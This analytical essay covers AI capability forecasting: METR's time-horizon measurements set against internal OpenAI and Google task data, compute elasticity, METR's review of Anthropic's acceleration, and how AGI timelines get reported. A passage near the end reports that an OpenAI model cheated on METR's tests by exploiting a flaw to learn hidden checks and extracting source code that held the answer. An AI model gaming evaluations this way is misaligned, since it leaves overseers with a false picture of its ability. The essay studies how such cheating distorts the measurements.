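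Witkin bases much of his criticism on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a computer marks every answer, and the environment doesn't change unless the AI system acts. The system doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to use scarce resources efficiently and can usually recover from a mistake. METR rated the tasks longer than a minute for "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. However, Kwa and colleagues found that success improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that realism affects the success rate more than how fast it improves.

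Witkin's other objections could also affect the trend. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. Of the 35 task families Witkin traced, 21 carried some risk that models had seen the tasks or answers in training. Remembered answers would inflate some results and not others. METR also paid its human testers by the hour, which could have encouraged them to work slowly and made the tasks look longer, but it also paid bonuses for speed, so the net effect is unclear.

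Marcus adds that METR's graph covers only software and that a 50% success rate does not show whether a model can perform reliably. He also notes that a software engineer's job may involve overseeing projects for months or years.

### Naam's comparison with company data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam tries to measure the gap. He estimates current models' 80% time horizon from their ECI scores, counting every five points as one doubling, then compares that estimate with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI agents.

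| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal tasks | 16 minutes, after adjustment | about 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate is longer by | 33 times | 41 times |

These ratios imply benchmark-based horizons of roughly six to nine hours. Naam's adjustment narrows the gap by raising OpenAI's figure, because some failures may be due to ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks or faulty tools. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. He also found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

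Part of the gap may come from measuring task length differently. METR measures a task by how long a capable newcomer needs, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google are using expert times, a tenfold correction reduces the gaps to factors of 3.3 for OpenAI and 4.1 for Google. That would remove about two-thirds of the doublings in the OpenAI gap. OpenAI's September report defines task length only as the time "a human" would take, so it isn't clear how much of this correction applies.

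The company data also have problems. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. On the Remote Labor Index, AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times as high as human evaluators did. If OpenAI's classifier also overstates success, the real gap is larger than Naam estimates, although checking the classifier against known outcomes should limit this error.

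Measured success also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. It cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). These changes could bias the trend upward if researchers learn which tasks agents do well, or downward if they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

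Even OpenAI says its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, so the dispute is about what the gap means. The strongest evidence against Naam's pessimism is METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Staff there who use the best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

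An AI agent can greatly increase a researcher's productivity even if it can only complete short tasks unattended. A researcher who checks the results can benefit from an agent that fails half the time. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data involved at least one human intervention. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. Forecasts of the pace of research should therefore use the gain from people and AI working together, while forecasts of full automation need success rates without human help.

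### Whether the gap is widening

With a fixed 40-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons, real work would stay only 19 months behind, because the gap is log₂(40), or 5.3, doublings at 3.6 months each. If real-work horizons double more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay grows with each milestone.

Naam says this is happening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. Google has published data for only one period, so its data can't show a trend. METR's logistic curve allows a rough check of OpenAI's published success rates for March and October. The table treats two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7.

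| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved somewhat more slowly than METR's benchmark trend. At 80% they barely improved, which agrees with Naam. But the 80% figures are fragile because they are extrapolated from much longer tasks. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, with a doubling time of six months. Success rates on tasks of a few minutes would make the 80% estimates more reliable.

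The difference matters a lot for a distant target. Suppose the benchmark-based 80% horizon is now six hours, the horizon on real work is nine minutes, and the target is one working month, or 167 hours.

| Forecast for | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 4.8 | 3.6 months | 1.4 years |
| Real work, fixed gap | 10.1 | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| Real work, slower growth | 10.1 | 5 months | 4.2 years |
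| Real work, much slower growth | 10.1 | 19 months | 16 years |

AI companies could narrow this range by keeping a fixed sample of past research tasks and running every new model on it. The results would show how fast the models are improving, regardless of which tasks researchers choose to delegate to them.

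## How much a capability trend depends on its inputs

A forecast that AI will manage a month of real work in three, four or 16 years assumes that the time horizon has a constant doubling time. Over several years, growth in the computing power behind the trend may slow. The effect would depend on the elasticity, which is the percentage change in a capability that follows a 1% change in an input. If the time horizon's elasticity to compute is 1, every doubling of compute doubles the horizon. If it is 0.3, a doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by only 23%, and a slowdown in compute would have little effect on the trend.

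### What each method gets wrong

Suppose a capability has been growing by b doublings a year, and the growth of one input then changes by Δ doublings a year. With an elasticity of ε, the capability now grows by b + εΔ doublings a year. Someone who extends the old trend still uses b, so after T years the size of the error, in doublings, is

εΔT

If the input slows down, Δ is negative and the extrapolation is too high.

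An input-based forecaster has to estimate the elasticity, e, and forecast the change in the input's growth, d. A forecaster who fits the model to the past pace predicts b + ed doublings a year. After T years the error is

(ed − εΔ)T

Extrapolation uses the same formula with ed set to zero. The input-based model is therefore more accurate if its correction to the trend is in the right direction and less than twice the correct size.

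In an invented example, compute has been doubling twice a year and the time horizon three times a year. A forecaster expects compute growth to be 0.8 doublings a year slower and estimates that the time horizon's elasticity with respect to compute is 1.2. The three-year forecast for the time horizon is therefore 1.2 × 0.8 × 3 ≈ 2.9 doublings below the trend line.

| What happens over three years | True shortfall from the trend | Extrapolation is off by | Input-based model is off by |
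|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slows by 1 doubling a year, elasticity 1.5 | 4.5 doublings | a factor of 23 | a factor of 3 |
| Compute slows by 1 doubling a year, elasticity 0.3 | 0.9 doublings | a factor of 1.9 | a factor of 3.9 |
| Compute doesn't slow | none | nothing | a factor of 7.4 |

The input-based model is more accurate in the first row. In the second, its compute forecast is good, but it is less accurate because its elasticity is too high. In the third, it is less accurate at any elasticity.

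A forecaster who can't tell which row applies can use a smaller correction. If the three cases are equally likely, applying half the correction gives an average error of 1.7 doublings, compared with 1.8 for extrapolation and 2.2 for the full correction.

### Why past data rarely reveal the elasticity

The same problem arises with Moore's law and Wright's law. Moore's law ties a technology's cost to time, while Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, ties it to cumulative production. The difference matters to a government that subsidises solar panels, because the extra production makes panels cheaper under Wright's law, but under Moore's law they would have become cheaper anyway.

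Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that nobody can tell the two laws apart while production grows exponentially. Measure cost and cumulative production relative to their starting values, and let cost fall at rate m and production grow at rate g:

cost = e^(−mt)

production = e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(production)/g. Putting that into the first gives

cost = production^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, and it follows from the two exponential trends alone. If cost falls by 10% a year and cumulative production grows by 25% a year, cost falls by 28% with every doubling of production. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly. But if growth in production drops to 5% a year, the predicted cost ten years later is 35% of its starting value under Moore's law and 79% under Wright's law.

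In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues backtested six such laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast costs best, but Moore's law was close behind. They also found that production tends to grow exponentially, which is why the two laws performed similarly. Accurate forecasts from either law are therefore weak evidence of how costs would change if production slowed.

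Putting both time and the input into one regression doesn't solve the problem. If the correlation between time and the logarithm of the input is 0.99, the standard error of the elasticity is about seven times as large as it would be if the two were unrelated. (The factor is 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation.)

An input's effect is easier to separate from the effect of time when something outside the technology forces the input to change. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022) studied the Second World War, when governments ordered military equipment because they needed it, not because it had become cheap. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to accumulated production and to the passage of time. In that case, the ratio m/g would overstate the elasticity by a factor of about two, because it attributes the whole fall to production.

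### Deriving the elasticity from a model

AI has had no comparable shock to its compute, so *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) relies on theory. It distinguishes training compute, which is used to train the finished model, from experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. Its derivation has four steps.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute. With γ for the horizon's elasticity to it, horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms).
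2. Algorithms improve through experiments, but ideas may get harder to find. The growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is experimental compute, A is the level of algorithms, λ is the benefit of more experiments and β is how fast ideas get harder. The rate can only be steady if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so algorithms end up growing at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute.
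3. Training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute. Substituting this into step 1 gives horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth.
4. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate, so γ(1 + λ/β) must have been constant. This is the overall elasticity, and it equals past horizon growth divided by past compute growth.

For OpenAI, which has the most data, compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the elasticity is close to 1. This means that halving compute growth would roughly halve horizon growth.

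Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. At the seven-month doubling time they used, the horizon grew 3.3-fold a year, and compute grew at roughly the same rate. γ is therefore about one half, so doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by about 40%. The rest of the elasticity comes from experimental compute improving the algorithms.

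The argument depends on step 2, which assumes that only compute can improve algorithms and leaves out both researchers and AI that does research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself without more compute. The ratio in step 4 is again Sahal's m/g, and it equals the elasticity only if compute drives all the progress. If half of algorithmic progress had come from something else that grew steadily, the past data would look the same, but the true elasticity would be about 0.75.

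An appendix adds labour to step 2. The result still holds if the research workforce grows at the same pace as compute, and Whitfill and colleagues find it plausible that growth in both would slow together. The result would not hold if AI did more and more of the research while compute growth stayed the same.

### The experimental evidence

The theory implies that γ is constant, so among models that use the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

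With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. The largest models fell below the line, perhaps because Llama's developers trained every size on the same data instead of giving larger models more data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only γ, because models within a family share the same algorithms. Comparing them can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments. This slowdown is the part of the theory most in doubt, and by the estimate above it accounts for about half of the elasticity.

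### Delays of up to seven years

Whitfill and colleagues turned the elasticity into dates using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as in the last projected year. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028, then slows.

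A one-month time horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success it arrives seven years later than a simple extrapolation would suggest. The higher success rate suffers more because AI reaches it later, so more of the remaining growth takes place after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate, the delay is

(years still to go when growth slows) × (1/f − 1)

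If the growth rate halves, the time to reach a milestone doubles, so one expected in a year arrives a year late and one expected in four years arrives four years late.

These dates assume the old seven-month doubling time. With METR's November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months, a trend starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon reaches one working month in about May 2027, well before the projected slowdown. The 80% horizon would reach it in roughly the first half of 2028. If recent growth continues until then, slower compute growth will delay these two milestones little or not at all, and the seven-year delay would apply only to more distant ones.

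The faster doubling time is also a problem for the theory, which says horizon growth should speed up only if compute growth does. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, offers an explanation that is still based on compute. The post puts horizon growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can increase a small part of its compute budget much faster than the whole, but only until that part is no longer small. The slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's data by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

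### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A better test would be a period in which the pace of progress changed while compute kept growing at the same rate. METR may have found one at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews.

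The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. The table compares several estimates of the speed-up, and a value of 1 means no change.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
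| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it) |

Anthropic reported an earlier figure of 1.7 in the technical document released with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate also depends on when the faster period is assumed to begin. In Anthropic's earlier calculations, quoted in *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, starting it with Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 1.86-fold speed-up, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. Starting it one model later, with Opus 4.6, gave a 4.28-fold speed-up. The later start produces a much steeper line because it comes just before the next model, Mythos Preview, which jumped by about eight points in two months.

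METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it is very unsure of that figure and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, an 80% share means that progress would be 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance.

That attribution relies mostly on evidence the public can't see. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two parts of it that METR could share. Researchers said AI had sped up work in their own areas, and they reported early signs of AI doing substantial research by itself. The acceleration also began around the time Claude could first write code unaided for hours, but that timing is only weak evidence of cause. Infobae reports that staff claimed a 12-fold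 productivity gain in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need those numbers to estimate an elasticity themselves. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

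There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR was also willing to contradict the company. In August Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level at which it had promised stronger safeguards. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

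### What else could explain the speed-up

Some of the measured acceleration may be a one-off jump. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, though it comes from a different calculation, and both results suggest that Anthropic's trend line overstates the change. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR does say that it took the twofold estimate more seriously because of this evidence, but outsiders can't check how much weight the evidence deserves.

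Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues. METR acknowledges this possibility, which would explain why the speed-up looks smaller when other developers' models are included. METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

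METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute Imas and Garicano, the economists who credit much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. A company can also spend more on experiments, data, staff and the compute that runs AI assistants. Sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* similarly observe that Anthropic's capital spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. (The newsletter's author works at OpenAI.)

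If elasticity is constant, fast growth in spending can't by itself explain an acceleration, because progress speeds up only when the input's growth rate rises. To double its rate of progress, a company whose inputs had been growing fourfold a year would need them to grow sixteenfold a year. Revenue provides a rough check because it helps pay for the inputs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies (not counting Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. On a log scale, the last rate is 1.8 times the first. But by Todd's account, combined growth sped up mainly because Anthropic, which had already been growing about tenfold a year, came to make up more of the total. There is therefore no sign that Anthropic's revenue growth rate doubled in late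 2025, though money from investors could have let its spending grow faster than its revenue.

The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistance runs on compute that a company pays for. If Anthropic ran ten times as many AI agents on its research, METR could credit the gain to AI while an economist credited it to higher spending, and both would be right. They would disagree only about what happens when spending or compute grows more slowly. According to thezvi, METR's data included what AI agents cost Anthropic to run over time, so Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by publishing those costs.

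The evidence supports an acceleration at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, probably by less than a factor of three. The 80% share is much less certain because estimating it requires separating the effect of AI assistance from other causes that grew at the same time.

### How strong is the feedback?

AI assistance can also strengthen itself, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Suppose it supplies a share k of all current progress, and that its contribution rises and falls with the overall pace. Then

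pace = progress from everything else / (1 − k)

When k reaches 1, AI progress can continue without any other input. METR's central guesses give k = 0.8/2.0 = 0.4. Keeping METR's 80% attribution but using Ord's lower speed-up of 1.4 gives 0.32/1.4, or about 0.23, while a threefold speed-up gives 1.6/3, or about 0.53.

Before METR's report came out, Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified model, that puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. METR's central estimate is two to four times as high but still well short of 1. The share may be rising, however. METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, so it isn't confident.

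### If compute growth slows

If AI assistance caused the speed-up, a slowdown in compute would matter less at first but more later. While k is below 1, the feedback from AI assistance multiplies the effect of every other input, so it also multiplies the loss when one of them slows. With k at 0.4, the elasticity to compute is eventually 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, times what it would be without feedback.

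The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole speed-up. The pace of progress in 2024 and 2025 is set at 1 and the present pace at 2. The original pace is assumed to be proportional to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

| Cause of the speed-up | Pace if compute growth stays the same | Pace if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 2, or more if k rises | 1.5 at first, then falling towards 1 |
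| Faster growth in other spending | 2 while that growth lasts | 1.5, or 1 if other spending slows as much |
| Catching up, or one unusually large training run | Back to 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, k is 0.5 because AI assistance supplies half of the present pace. When compute growth halves, progress from everything else falls from 1 to 0.5. AI's contribution is still 1 at first, but it shrinks as new models improve more slowly, until the total is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. If k reached 1 before compute slowed, this calculation would fail, because progress could continue on AI research alone. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that this does not happen.

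A compute slowdown would therefore do little at first to show whether AI assistance or other spending caused the acceleration. Several more months of steady compute growth would better test the third explanation, a catch-up or a single jump, because its effect should fade while the effects of the other two should not.

The elasticity hardly affects the dates of milestones that AI is likely to reach before compute slows, because Δ is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for later ones. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away when compute growth halves. Reaching it would take three years at the recent 3.6 months per doubling, but six if horizon growth also halves. A forecaster can narrow that range only with better evidence on the elasticity. That evidence could come from an outside shock to one company's compute, such as a late data centre or a shortage of chips. If the company's models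 then improved more slowly than those of rivals with normal supplies, forecasters could use the difference to measure the effect of compute, much as researchers used wartime orders to measure the effect of production.

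## How forecasts of fast-moving fields should be reported

AI forecasts usually reach the public as a single date, which can't show that a milestone may be three years away or six, depending on an elasticity nobody has measured. A reader who sees "AGI by 2027" can't tell whether 2027 is the forecaster's most likely year or the middle of a wide range, what counts as AGI, or when the forecaster last looked at the evidence.

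### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

A forecast's mode is the most likely date, and its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. For AI milestones, the mode is usually earlier than the median, because a milestone can't arrive before today but might take decades.

Kokotajlo's forecast of August 2026 shows how far apart the two can be. Lifland and colleagues published it as three percentiles: a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Counted from mid-August 2026, those dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months away. Each wait is roughly three times the one before, which fits a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, is ln(3)/1.28, or 0.86, because the 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations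 above its median. Then

mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 15 × 0.48 ≈ 7 months

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 15 × 1.45 ≈ 22 months

So a journalist could accurately report the same forecast as March 2027 (the mode), November 2027 (the median) or June 2028 (the mean).

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the AI Futures Project began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year. The title gives only the year, but Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he expected slower progress in about four cases out of five.

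In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the team had pushed its forecast back. AI Futures Project objects that the newspapers compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's output at median settings. The newspapers also mistook the default settings on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, when they were Lifland's. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of The Guardian's story, did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

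Nine months later, Voss (2026) attached the same year to a different milestone, reporting in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years instead of seven. By the time the article appeared in October, Kokotajlo had twice revised his forecasts towards earlier dates.

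The table gives both forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

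In August 2026, both again moved their dates for an automated coder earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That revision relied mainly on METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

Kokotajlo's dates moved later three times in a row, then earlier three times. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so a long run in one direction suggests that they are adjusting too slowly. A run of three is too short to show this, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

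Revisions can also combine new evidence about AI progress with changed estimates of what a milestone requires. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his date for an automated coder forward by about a year and a half. The reasons AI Futures Project lists include newly tested models and a shorter estimated doubling time. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That is a reduction of 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his doubling time of four months. Roughly a third of the revision therefore came from his changed estimate of the requirement, although the impressive results of Claude Opus 4.6 had prompted that change.

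Reporting only the mode can also exaggerate small changes in belief. If someone gives two answers probabilities of 45% and 40%, then later 40% and 45%, their mode changes even though each probability has moved only five points. When LEAP asked its panel a second time how AI's impact would compare with that of earlier technologies, the share of experts whose most likely answer was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, although 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast.

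### Medians with a condition attached

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 included a two-part question about AGI. Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050.

The heading over the result in LEAP's write-up shortens this to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like an even chance by 2050. But the 2050 covers only the cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance by 2050 is

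0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The unconditional median is the year in which the overall chance reaches 50%. By then the conditional chance must be 62.5% (0.50/0.80), which happens after 2050. How long after depends on the rest of the distribution. If the remaining probability is spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the unconditional median is 2062 or 2063. If the rate of arrival halves every 15 years, it is about 2056.

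Even the 40% is approximate, because it is the product of the medians of two separate questions, and panelists who think AGI more likely may also expect it sooner. LEAP could calculate each panelist's probability of AGI by 2050 and publish the median. The forecast is also for when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which could be some time after the technology arrives.

The AI Futures forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, their dates have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, according to AI Futures Project, the forecasters hadn't settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. Under the current assumption, Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by November 2027. A one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that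 date would lower this to 40%. A reader who compares his January and August dates without knowing about the new assumption could mistake its effect for a change in his views on AI progress.

### Measurements need their conventions stated

Numbers that look like plain observations also depend on choices. In a January 2026 note, a main contributor to the time-horizon paper complained that many readers overstate the precision of its measurements (METR, 2026). MIT Technology Review made a similar point about the paper's chart, which people often misinterpreted because its measures are complex, according to Newsroom America.

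On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fit had included a penalty on the square of the slope, which made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve stays above 50% for too long and falls below 80% too soon, so the 50% horizon came out too high and the 80% horizon too low. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

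The correction explains why METR now gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, down from the 14.5 hours that METR's Joel Becker quoted to Lee. The table shows how other reasonable choices would change the estimate for the same model. The third and fourth rows apply METR's typical percentages for leading models.

| Choice | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the correction | About 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12 hours |
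| Counting every task longer than eight hours as eight | 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | About 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Using only tasks that METR hasn't made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The adjustment for errors is large because the task lengths are rough estimates. METR estimates that 80% of the lengths its researchers guessed are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. All these figures fall within or very close to METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, so a report that gave the interval would have needed less correction in March than one that gave only 14.5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots next to the horizons so that readers can see how well the curve fits.

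Scoring rules can matter more than curve fitting. In June tests, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some attempts the model exploited a flaw in the test to learn about hidden checks, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
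|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which can understate the model's ability because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

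A growth rate also needs a label giving the version of the task suite used to estimate it. METR reports that changing its suite in January 2026 shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR sets a good example in its tracker by naming the suite version, keeping a dated list of changes and warning that the tracker isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May, the tracker had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

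### Distributions, scenarios or no number at all

Publishing a forecast's full probability distribution lets readers choose the part they need. A reply to *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people should concentrate on short timelines even if long ones are quite possible, because early arrival is riskier and plans for it can be more specific. A reader who accepts that advice needs the 10th percentile, while one deciding whether to train for a 30-year career needs the 90th. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave similar 10th percentiles for the arrival of an automated coder, January and June 2027 respectively, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070.

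The objection to distributions is that they can look more scientific than they are. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop its fan charts, which had shown shaded bands of probability around its inflation forecast since the 1990s. He found their conceptual basis weak and thought they gave the public little information that the Bank couldn't state more directly. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios instead, to help people understand its decisions and the risks it had weighed.

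The OECD took this approach to AI in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), with four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030. Sarma and colleagues compare such scenarios to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for early AGI in the same way. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help a minister decide without also knowing how each policy would change that chance.

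Scenarios have their own problems. Bernanke was advising a central bank, which sets the interest rate and can say how it would respond in each case. A government reading about four futures for AI controls much less. A "plausible" scenario could have a 5% or a 40% chance of happening, so nobody can score the scenarios afterwards or tell how much money to spend preparing for each one.

The more detailed a scenario is, the less likely it is to come true. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is valuable even if any one of them is unlikely. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. *AI 2027* is full of specific details, yet many readers took it as a forecast with one date. By Lifland and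 Kokotajlo's own grading, events have since run at roughly three-quarters of its pace.

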